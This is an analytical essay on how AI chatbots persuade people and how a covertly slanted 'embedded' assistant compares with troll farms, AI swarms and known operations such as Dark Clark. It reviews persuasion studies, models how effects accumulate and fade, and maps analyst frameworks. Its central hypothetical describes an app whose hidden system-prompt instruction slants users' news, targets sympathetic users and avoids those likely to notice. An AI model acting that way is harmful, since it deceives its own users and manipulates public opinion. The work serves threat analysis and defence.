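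Opinions about candidates move less than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments around several recent elections and a ballot measure, reports that a conversation favouring one candidate raised support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does.

### From opinions to acts

A sponsor may care less about what the haulier thinks than about whether she signs, shares or writes. The third study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign.

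A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points.

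These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to what she does. With 8 or 15 versions to compare, only a strong relationship would have been detectable, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures. The finding is still a good reason not to use belief shift to measure how many people will act.

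Opinions also changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. If the haulier already thinks the sanctions are a nuisance, the app does not need months to persuade her. It could tell from what she reads and writes that she is sympathetic, and offer to draft the letter in the week when it would matter. Of all the stages in the table, the request for an act has the best experimental support and depends least on effects built up beforehand.

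In those experiments, however, the chatbot argued openly for several minutes. Nobody has measured how many people act on a passing suggestion from an assistant they are using for something else.

### How long the effects last

The evidence on how persuasive effects fade comes mainly from researchers who contacted participants again after a single study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports a similar figure, about one-third, for the candidate experiments.

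The study of expert persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

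Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) included a two-month follow-up and, according to its title, found a lasting effect. Conspiracy theories may be a special case. A belief based on specific factual claims can lose its support when someone learns that they are wrong, whereas an opinion on sanctions depends on weighing costs against benefits, and the following week's news can reverse a change in that opinion.

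The participants also had one conversation and then went months without another, whereas an embedded agent would talk with its users repeatedly. The researchers say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. A few studies have followed people who were exposed for weeks.

#### Four weeks of conversation

Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they varied how much it behaved like someone seeking a relationship, for example by claiming feelings and experiences of its own. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later.

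After four weeks, belief that AI systems are really conscious was about 5 points out of 100 higher among people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model than among those whose model had kept its distance. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference was under 1 point and could have been chance. This is some of the best evidence that repeated contact can shift a belief when one conversation has no clear lasting effect. The researchers had not told the model to argue that AI systems are conscious.

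The result doesn't prove that the daily effects added up, because the single conversation's effect may have faded over the month. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the long or short trial. Most people have thought less about machine consciousness than about taxes or war, so the belief was probably easy to shift.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used a similar routine of at least five minutes of ChatGPT a day for 28 days. It reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Neither trial was designed to change political views.

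Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Talk2AI*. They had Italian adults argue with the same model about the same subject, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks, and asked after each session how far the conversation had changed their views. Their dataset lets other researchers compare the fourth conversation with the first. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed everything to the required standard, which illustrates why such data are scarce.

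#### Seven weeks of a different feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real-world test of slow tilting, though it studied a social media feed rather than a chatbot. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on one of two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. The other was X's algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts. The researchers found that the algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

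Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved slightly to the right on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Users' party identification and their coldness towards the other side did not change.

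Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues say this is because the algorithm had led these users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Another reason may be that the algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it and may respond differently from those who never changed the setting.

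The study shows no hidden sponsor, but the feed worked as the haulier's app would, by choosing and ordering material people had come to read anyway. The study also suggests how an effect could outlast the intervention that caused it. An app that signed the haulier up for two newsletters opposed to the sanctions would have changed what she read for as long as she stayed subscribed.

### A simple model of accumulation

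A short calculation shows how much depends on fading. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what any real operation would achieve. Suppose the slant pushes an average user by *d* points a week on a 100-point scale, and a share *λ* of whatever effect has built up disappears each week. The effect after *n* weeks is then what is left of the previous week's effect plus the new push:

E(n) = (1 − λ) × E(n − 1) + d

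The effect grows until it reaches *d*/*λ*, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. If an effect loses half its size in *h* weeks, then *λ* = 1 − 2^(−1/h). A half-life of four weeks gives a *λ* of about 0.159, and a half-life of 26 weeks gives about 0.026. The table uses a push of 0.2 points a week.

| Half-life of the effect | After 13 weeks | After 52 weeks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
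| 13 weeks | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 26 weeks | 2.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| No fading | 2.6 | 10.4 | None |

The same weekly push produces an effect of 1.3 points after a year with the shorter half-life and 5.7 with the longer one. Over 13 weeks the half-life matters much less. The long, patient operation that people worry about makes sense only if effects fade slowly. With a four-week half-life, the effect reaches three-quarters of its ceiling in eight weeks, so a sponsor targeting an autumn vote would gain almost nothing by starting to slant the briefings the previous autumn. It would do better to run an honest app until the summer, which would also leave less for anyone to discover.

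#### Choosing the numbers

Nobody has measured *d* for a hidden slant in an everyday assistant, but two rough comparisons suggest that 0.2 is not too high. It is less than the 0.3 points associated with each extra claim in the *Levers* experiments, although those claims came in a conversation devoted to persuasion. The X study gives a larger figure. Assuming that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, 0.12 standard deviations is 3 points, and producing that shift in seven weeks would take a push of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points a week, depending on the half-life. But a social media feed covers every political subject and may take up an hour of someone's day, while the haulier's app slants a few lines.

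The follow-up studies imply different half-lives. If 36% to 42% of an effect remains after a month, the half-life is about three weeks. If about 15% remains after ten months, the half-life is closer to 15 weeks. If the half-life stayed at three weeks, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, which could explain the difference, but the same pattern would appear if most of an effect faded quickly and a small part lasted.

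To allow for that in the model, suppose 15% of each weekly push lasts indefinitely and the rest has a half-life of two and a half weeks, which fits both follow-ups reasonably well. A push of 0.2 points a week would then add up to about 2.3 points after a year, and the total would still be rising by 0.03 points a week. The lowest and highest plausible values for the ten-month effect give a range of about 1 to 3 points after a year. One open conversation about a candidate has an effect of about that size when measured immediately afterwards.

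### What would break the model

In the model, the fiftieth push works as well as the first. People may instead get used to an assistant's arguments, or may already have been persuaded as far as they can be. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that within single long conversations, participants became less and less likely to change their position, and from the 21st turn they rarely did. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones at first but only 4 points more by the twentieth session, while helpfulness ratings for the two kinds of model did not diverge over the month. A sponsor who relied on an assistant's charm would probably lose influence faster than one who relied on its usefulness.

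The haulier also hears from rival sources, such as other drivers, her trade association's newsletter and the radio in the cab. The follow-up studies already include some of this exposure, because their participants went back to their ordinary lives. But as a vote approaches, both sides campaign harder and people hear more about the issue. The effect would then fade faster in the weeks when the sponsor most needs it to last.

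The longer an operation runs, the more likely it is to be discovered, even if the weekly risk is small. If the chance of exposure were 1% a week, an operation would have a 59% chance of lasting a year undiscovered, and at 5% a week the chance would be 7%. These weekly rates are invented for illustration. Because all the users share the same app, one suspicious employee could end the operation for everybody. Users who learned that a foreign government had been choosing their news might then move further against its position than the app had moved them towards it, an effect the equation leaves out.

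The model could also underestimate the effect. When a push changes a habit, as when users on X followed new accounts, the sponsor gets further pushes without doing anything. The model also describes only an average. A shift of 2 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one user in ten moved by 20 points and the rest not at all. The second would be far more useful to a sponsor before a close vote.

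### The sceptical case

Sceptics object first that the large effects come from experiments whose participants agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics and were paid to do it. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside controlled experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues accept the point in all three of their studies. *Levers* notes that AI was most persuasive in long, information-heavy conversations, which may be the hardest conditions to reproduce in ordinary life.

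An embedded agent avoids part of this problem. The haulier opens her app for the fuel news, so the sponsor doesn't have to tempt her into a debate. But debates produced the shifts of 9 to 13 points, and without one the sponsor gets her regular attention but delivers a far smaller dose of persuasion. The X experiment is a better guide here than any of the chatbot studies, because its participants already used the service. They were paid to stay on a particular feed but not to pay attention to its politics, and their opinions still shifted slightly.

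The second objection is that people hold firm views about politics. There is good evidence for this where identity is involved. Seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm did not change party loyalty, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's authors works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 people exchanged views with a model over three rounds and moved towards its position more slowly on political subjects than on others.

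Opinions did shift, however, in every version of the experiment, and the model's supposed country of origin made no difference to how persuasive it was. Initial disagreement doesn't protect people much either. In the study of expert persuaders, 48% of those who initially opposed the position they were assigned to hear supported it after talking to the AI. People are probably better protected when they care about a subject and have thought about it. A sponsor could therefore choose a subject on which many voters have no settled view, such as the renewal of trade sanctions.

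The third objection is that personalisation, supposedly an embedded agent's great advantage, adds little. In the *Levers* experiments, telling the model about the user added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which neither customised messages nor long conversations with a bot did better than a single basic argument. The two differ on conversation, which *Levers* found 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier chats also had mostly null effects, although participants clearly noticed it.

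People who worry about this can answer that the models in these tests knew little about each person. In *Levers*, the model knew the person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some conditions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with a year of someone's letters and searches knows far more, and could learn by trial and error which arguments that person responds to. This is a real gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that such an assistant would have a large effect.

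A sponsor can use personal information to choose which users to target, not only to tailor arguments. It can work out who already agrees and ask only those people to act. The petition experiments suggest that requests succeed with this group. It can also leave alone the users who follow the subject closely, since they are harder to persuade and more likely to notice that a story is missing.

The last dispute is over what small effects imply. A researcher on the X study told PsyPost that its effects were small by the usual conventions, but that they had appeared within seven weeks, while people spend years on such feeds. That is a reason to run longer studies, but it does not justify scaling the seven-week result up to a year. The effect may have levelled off in week five, and Gauthier and colleagues could not have detected this because they asked about these issues only once, in the survey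 at the end.

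## How the threat compares with traditional information operations

The neighbouring state's government could try to weaken support for sanctions without an app, by running a traditional information operation that spreads content through fake accounts, fake outlets or planted stories. States have done this for years, and investigators have published a good deal about how these operations work and how much they achieve.

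### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin financed. According to Swed and Giemza in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, it used hundreds of workers to run bots and fake accounts on several social media platforms for its campaign around the 2016 American presidential election. Many of the accounts posed as ordinary Americans.

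*Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) cites work by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University. They sorted the agency's Twitter accounts into five types by function and found that the network went through three phases: introduction, growth and amplification. An account needed followers before its political posts could have influence, and much of what it posted to get them was harmless. On the evening of the first Clinton-Trump debate, 15 of the agency's accounts repeated a joke that began "Is this a public library or a typhoid ward?" About 40% of the agency's posts that evening were retweets.

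Facebook told Congress in 2017 that posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency might have reached 126 million people on its platform. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the effect of the agency's campaign on Twitter. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 election campaign and matched the answers to the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and exposure was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

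The study covers only one platform, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect. It also doesn't cover Russia's hacking and leaking of Democratic emails, which was a separate operation. But its findings fit the wider evidence. CREST's *Disinformation*, a British research centre's review of lessons from the 2024 elections, calls direct exposure to influence operations in the United States "tiny" and concludes that the operations, if they work at all, must work by some other route. News coverage is one such route.

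### The false fronts of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to two operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Both tried to get their material into real institutions and news outlets.

Dark Clark worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used the invented name Mia Clark to run a think tank called the Social Research Center. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Its staff apparently did not know that their employers were in Russia.

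In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did. A Polish news report on the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In Bolivia, during anti-government protests, the group spread a fake recording in which a state water company official appeared to say the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government officially denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of an NBC News story.

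Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and making fake material was a minority of what they did with AI. OpenAI learned about their work from those reports. Linvill told KJZZ that the operators wanted a shortcut, and "in this case it helped get them caught".

The Bogus Bylines operation invented seven Western journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails pitching them to editors. Roughly a dozen small and medium outlets ran almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operation also wrote social media comments, which hardly anyone answered.

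OpenAI concluded that stories planted in established media had reached more people than fake accounts had. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI also found that AI had made the writing faster and more fluent, but that the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

### More output, more influence?

AI has made information operations more common. Mako (2026) reports in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* that one in four foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools. It is much less certain whether the extra output has increased their influence.

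Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in bulk. These examples show how propagandists use AI to produce material, but not whether the material persuaded anyone.

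DiResta writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Her example, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, is a set of six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. X later announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that made the news, and Linvill's reconstruction suggested that the network had essentially no audience.

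*Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, finds that AI has made influence campaigns faster and larger but that the quality of their content remains low. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* instead finds that campaigns are becoming more sophisticated. It describes Russian and Chinese accounts on X that flood the platform less and behave more like people. The company used its own machine-learning method to decide which accounts to count, so its finding depends on how well that method works.

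Persuasion may also be the wrong test of whether an operation works. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russia's operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. They introduce a study by Clemson researchers, including Linvill and Warren, that tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into people's Google searches. The fake recording in Bolivia fits this description because it forced the government to talk about its water supply during a crisis, whether or not many people in La Paz believed it.

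It is hard to make a story dominate public conversation through an embedded agent, because the story has to be public and the haulier's briefing is private. Her app is better suited to changing private opinion on a dull subject and to producing letters.

### The two kinds compared

| | Traditional operation | Embedded agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it reaches people | Posts, sites and planted stories that compete for attention | Through work the user has asked for |
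| Source of trust | Borrowed from invented people, real outlets or real experts | Earned by being useful every day |
| Fit to the individual | Usually by group, language or community | Potentially by person, from memory and mail |
| Feedback | Likes, views and press coverage, mostly visible to anyone | What each user opens, keeps and sends |
| Cost per person | Very low for a glimpse; higher for a planted story that gets read | Running costs for every user, which subscriptions may cover |
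| What outsiders can see | The posts and articles, but not the login data | The app, but not other people's conversations |
| Attribution | Technical traces, operators' mistakes and payments | Ownership records, instructions, logs and staff |
| On exposure | Operators lose accounts and start again | Users may leave all at once |

#### Reach and trust

Getting noticed is the hardest part of a traditional operation, as the tweets without likes suggest. Dark Clark got round this by having other people publish its story, but each success required forged emails, a school willing to hold an event and an editor willing to print the result. An operation inside the haulier's app doesn't have this problem, because she already uses the app every morning. The difficulty comes earlier, in building a product that people will install and keep.

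Fake fronts usually borrow their credibility. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the International Burke Institute, the Russian-run think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, listed at least three Council experts who had never heard of it. One phone call to a listed expert can destroy that credibility. But if a haulier trusts her app because it has been right about fuel duty, a phone call to check would confirm that the app was right.

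The Social Research Center is a partial exception. It employed real researchers who produced real work, so part of its credibility was genuine, like the app's. But its readers could ignore its articles or compare them with other sources, whereas the haulier uses her app to decide what to read.

#### Fit and feedback

Vinci, the former CIA officer, writes that AI can tailor content to one person's beliefs in seconds, and that this work once took well-paid teams weeks. An assistant with access to a person's correspondence has to guess less about those beliefs than an operator who has only the person's public posts. The experiments on persuasion give little reason to think that tailored arguments work much better than general ones, so the assistant's greater advantage may be in knowing whom to ask to write a letter.

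Traditional operations get poor feedback partly because the operators distort it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Dark Clark's staff asked ChatGPT to find incidents in their target countries that they could take credit for even if they had not been involved. Their superiors may have thought the operation more successful than OpenAI did. An embedded agent would record what each user clicked and which sentences they kept. Those records are harder to embellish than a memo, but they don't measure opinion. A contractor paid by results could present a rise in clicks on sanctions stories as a change in opinion, and a ministry would have trouble proving otherwise.

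#### Cost

According to a February 2018 US indictment, the budget of the Internet Research Agency's wider project was more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016. Two years at that rate would cost $30 million, or about 24 cents for each of the 126 million people who Facebook estimated may have seen the agency's posts. The true cost per person was probably lower, since the money also paid for work on other platforms and in other countries. But many of those people may have seen only one post and scrolled past it.

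Each user of an app costs the sponsor money for as long as she uses it. If serving one person cost a dollar a month (an invented figure), 100,000 users would cost $1.2 million a year, on top of building and advertising the product. At that rate, the app would cost 50 times as much per person as the agency's posts, for perhaps several hundred times as much contact. Unlike a troll farm, the app could cover its costs with subscriptions. A sponsor who instead poisons the memory of someone else's assistant pays almost nothing, but has far less control.

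#### What outsiders can see

Anyone could read the agency's tweets, and researchers still do years later, but each copy of the haulier's briefing goes to only one person. An investigator can install the app and test it, but can see what other users received only if they share it. CREST anticipated this problem, noting that agents increasingly mediate information, which is becoming "more bespoke". It recommends that researchers find ways for people to donate their data without losing their privacy.

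A traditional operation leaves public posts that outsiders can study, but a platform removes much of that advantage when it deletes the posts without sharing a copy. Platforms used to give outside researchers the posts from networks they had removed, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses from 2019 to 2024. The observatory has since closed. X released so little about its 200,000 accounts that DiResta could not tell what 199,800 of them had been doing.

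#### Attribution

Working out who runs an operation is difficult in both cases. DiResta explains that login records may make a platform confident that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. One of the Iranian journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer, but The Straits Times reports that Instagram's public transparency page placed his account in Iran. OpenAI did not name the organisation behind either operation, but it noticed that Dark Clark's operators asked about Politology, a group thought to be the successor to Prigozhin's Wagner mercenary company, much more often than about any other Russian organisation.

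An embedded agent has no fake profile to trace, but somebody owns the app, pays for its servers and writes its instructions. If the app runs on a rented model, its system prompt passes through the model provider's computers, so the provider could in principle read the instruction about sanctions, as OpenAI read Dark Clark's memos. A sponsor can avoid this scrutiny by running an openly available model on its own machines. The slant itself is weak evidence of who is responsible, because exporters, a foreign ministry or a model with an unintended bias could all produce the same briefing.

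#### Exposure

Traditional operations can continue after they are exposed. OpenAI first exposed Stop News, a Russian operation, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes it at work again, targeting Africa and Britain and making videos with other companies' AI tools. After the US Justice Department seized dozens of websites belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates real news sites, replacements were online within 24 hours, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West*.

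An exposed fake news site is easy to replace, because new web addresses are easy to buy and most of its readers had no relationship with it. An app is harder to replace. If a newspaper revealed who owned the haulier's app, users could delete it the same day, and a replacement would start with none of them. If an outsider has tampered with an honest assistant, the company can remove the false memory or block the planted page and keep its customers, so the sponsor loses its access but not a product of its own.

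### Which one a sponsor would choose

An embedded agent looks attractive on several of these counts. It leaves no public posts for researchers to collect, it doesn't have to win a stranger's attention, and it can avoid trying to influence any user who seems likely to notice. Investigators have caught many traditional operations by finding the same text on several accounts. Briefings written separately for each reader don't share text in this way, though they do leave out the same information.

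A serious drawback of these operations is that they need users. The AiFrame browser extensions had about 260,000 users by one count, which would be less than 1% of the electorate even if all of them lived in a country with 30 million voters. The illustrative model of accumulation gave an average shift of only 1 to 3 points out of 100 after a year. A state also can't choose who installs its app, and the people who want a haulage briefing may live in constituencies where the result isn't close.

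Records are another protection. The agency's workers were in St Petersburg, where American courts could not reach them. A company that sells an app in the haulier's country has staff, invoices and old versions of the app's instructions, and an employee who finds evidence of the operation can take it to a journalist. This protection is weaker if the developer is based abroad, and it only helps once somebody has a reason to look.

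On balance, a government with one autumn vote to influence and no app already in place would do better with planted stories. These are cheaper, faster and easy to disown, and if they fail, the government can try again the next week. An embedded agent makes more sense for a sponsor who already controls a popular assistant and only has to add a few sentences to its system prompt. It could also suit a narrow target such as parliamentary staff, though nobody has shown that a sponsor could get a compromised assistant to such a group and keep it there.

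The lack of known cases does not settle any of this. Investigators have looked for fake accounts for ten years and have hardly begun to look for slanted assistants, so the public record would contain far more fake accounts even if both were common.

### Agent swarms

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared campaign goal. It falls between the troll farm and the embedded agent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) brought the idea to wide attention. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that paper, explains what has changed. Bots were repetitive and bad at conversation, while human operators were convincing but slow and expensive. Agents with memory, tools and their own accounts can write in different voices and join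 a discussion at different times while pushing the same story, so a handful of operators can make that story look like popular opinion.

A swarm reaches people much as a traditional operation does, by approaching strangers through fake accounts, and it has to hold their attention. It can then remember a person, talk to them for weeks and adjust to their replies, as an embedded agent can. But it doesn't have the embedded agent's access to their email or its control over which news they see.

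A swarm's traces are public but hard to interpret. Olejnik and colleagues argue that no single post or account need look suspicious, so investigators have to study behaviour across many accounts over time. The haulier's briefings pose the same problem, and outsiders cannot collect them as they can a swarm's posts.

*هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟*, a summary of a New York Times report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, describes early versions of the threat. In Iranian, Chinese and Israeli networks, hundreds of agents, some running on openly available Chinese models, created fake accounts and posted political content with little human help. An Israeli company, IntelEye, admitted buying 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 were active. It called the project a safety test and said the accounts had only limited success in engaging people. The agents needed little human labour,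 but they still had trouble finding an audience, as traditional operations do.

#### Before and after generative AI

If swarms were already common, coordinated posting should look different from how it looked in 2016. Cho and Yoon tried to test this by comparing seven hours of posts from a presidential debate evening in 2016 with seven hours from one in 2024. The 2016 set contained 1,063 posts by the Internet Research Agency, and the 2024 set contained 132,923 posts about the election.

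| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Retweets | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average overlap in wording among posts on the same topic (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Posts sharing a second with another post, in equal samples | 91% | 8% |
| The same, within the most synchronised topic | 13% | 63% |

Cho and Yoon interpret this as a shift from copying messages to writing new ones, with timing concentrated around particular stories. They say the pattern is consistent with the use of generative AI, but that they have not shown that AI caused it.

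The comparison is weaker than even that caution suggests. It sets posts from a known Russian troll operation in 2016 against posts from anybody who wrote about the election in 2024. Cho and Yoon illustrate varied wording with posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, but several of these read like headlines, and one carries the hashtag of an Australian news channel. News outlets reporting the same event will naturally use different words. People were still retweeting on X in 2024, so the near-absence of retweets from that year's data probably reflects the collection method, a possibility that Cho and Yoon raise in general terms.

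The fall in synchrony from 91% to 8% also has a simpler explanation. To match the size of the 2016 set, the researchers kept a random one in 125 of the 2024 posts. The full set has about five posts a second, so nearly every post in it shared its second with another, and discarding 99% of them removed most of these overlaps. The bursts of up to 26 posts a second within one topic are harder to explain away. Automated accounts may well have produced some of them, but spam or scheduled news posts might have too. The study doesn't establish that an AI-run network was active in 2024, but someone could apply its measures to a known one.

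Because real data are scarce, Olejnik and colleagues built a simulation with up to 100,000 artificial users. It tracks each message from publication to visibility, to an actual encounter, to any change in the reader, and compares the result with a run without the operators. The researchers set the rules that determine the size of that change, so the simulation cannot estimate real-world persuasion. It is still useful because it separates the steps at which a campaign can fail. Most of the 705,864 tweets in the 2022 networks seem to have failed at the encounter step. An embedded agent almost always gets past that step, so the main uncertainty is its effect on the reader.

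### Do the analysts' frameworks still work?

Investigators use a few shared frameworks to describe and compare operations. The main ones are all based on cases with public content, and they fit the haulier's app unevenly.

#### Actor, behaviour, content

In 2019 Camille François proposed the simplest scheme for describing influence operations. It covers who is behind a campaign, what deceptive behaviour they use and what is wrong with the content. Each category suggests a different remedy. For example, a platform can remove a network of fake accounts for its behaviour without deciding whether the posts are true. According to Graphika, researchers at Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI used the scheme in January 2023 to predict how language models would change influence operations. They expected changes in all three categories, including more actors and more outsourcing.

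The actor question applies to the app unchanged. Behaviour needs a new meaning, since the app is a single program following an instruction its user can't see, rather than a group of fake accounts acting together. The scheme nearly fails on content, because the stories are true and the problem is which ones the app picks. In 2020 Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the research group EU DisinfoLab, suggested adding a D for distribution. He had social media platforms in mind, but the problem with the haulier's app is also almost entirely one of distribution.

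#### The DISARM framework

DISARM is a shared catalogue of the tactics used in influence operations. Its layout follows that of a similar catalogue of hacking techniques, and it divides an operation into planning, preparation, execution and assessment phases. Analysts use it to record operations in common terms so that others can compare them.

| Step in DISARM | In the haulier's app | Does it carry over? |
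|---|---|---|
| Set objectives and analyse the audience | Weaken support for sanctions; learn from users' questions and letters | Yes, with better data |
| Develop narratives | A steady emphasis on what sanctions cost | Yes, though no text need state the narrative |
| Develop content | Summaries and suggested sentences, written on request | Partly: there is no finished item to catalogue |
| Establish accounts, sites and other assets | Buy or build the app | Partly: one asset replaces many |
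| Establish legitimacy | Be useful; collect good reviews | Yes |
| Choose channels, test the message in public and deliver it | The app is the channel | Mostly assumes public content |
| Maximise exposure | Nothing to amplify | Assumes public content |
| Drive offline activity | Offer to draft a letter to a member of parliament | Yes |
| Persist | Memory, habit and subscriptions | Yes, in a different form |
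| Assess effectiveness | Clicks, edits and letters sent | Yes, with better data |

DISARM's planning and assessment stages therefore apply almost unchanged, but the stages between them fit poorly. Defenders have learned to look for the steps that spread content because those are the easiest to notice. An analyst who used DISARM to describe the haulier's app would record nothing for those steps and might conclude that little had happened. DISARM also has no obvious entries for leaving a story out or for attaching caveats to one option but not another. Analysts could add them, since DISARM is open to new entries, but they would need a way to record a pattern across many private outputs instead of a link to a post.

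#### The Breakout Scale

The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale to rate the operations it finds. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and reaches no new community. A Category 2 campaign either reaches new communities on one platform or runs on several platforms without reaching any. A Category 3 campaign reaches new communities on several platforms. A campaign reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick it up, Category 5 when politicians or celebrities repeat it, and Category 6 when it leads to a policy response or includes a call to violence.

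Qazinform reports OpenAI's ratings for the October operations. Bogus Bylines got a 4 for its articles and a 2 for its comments. Dark Clark got a 5, the first OpenAI had given, because there was evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The scale is practical because an analyst can apply it within days using public evidence. It also limits the effect of exaggerated claims by operators, since ratings depend on politicians' actual remarks rather than the operators' memos about them. However, the scale measures spread rather than changes in belief, and nobody has shown that the Polish politician's comment changed any reader's view of Ukraine.

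A literal reading of the scale would put the haulier's app in Category 1 or leave it unrated, because the app posts nothing and so has no communities to break out of. The rating would be the same with 100 users or ten million. The operation would jump to Category 5 if a member of parliament quoted one of the letters in a debate, and to Category 6 if parliament let the sanctions lapse because of the letters. An analyst could give either of these higher ratings only after connecting the letters to the app, and by then the operation would already have been discovered.

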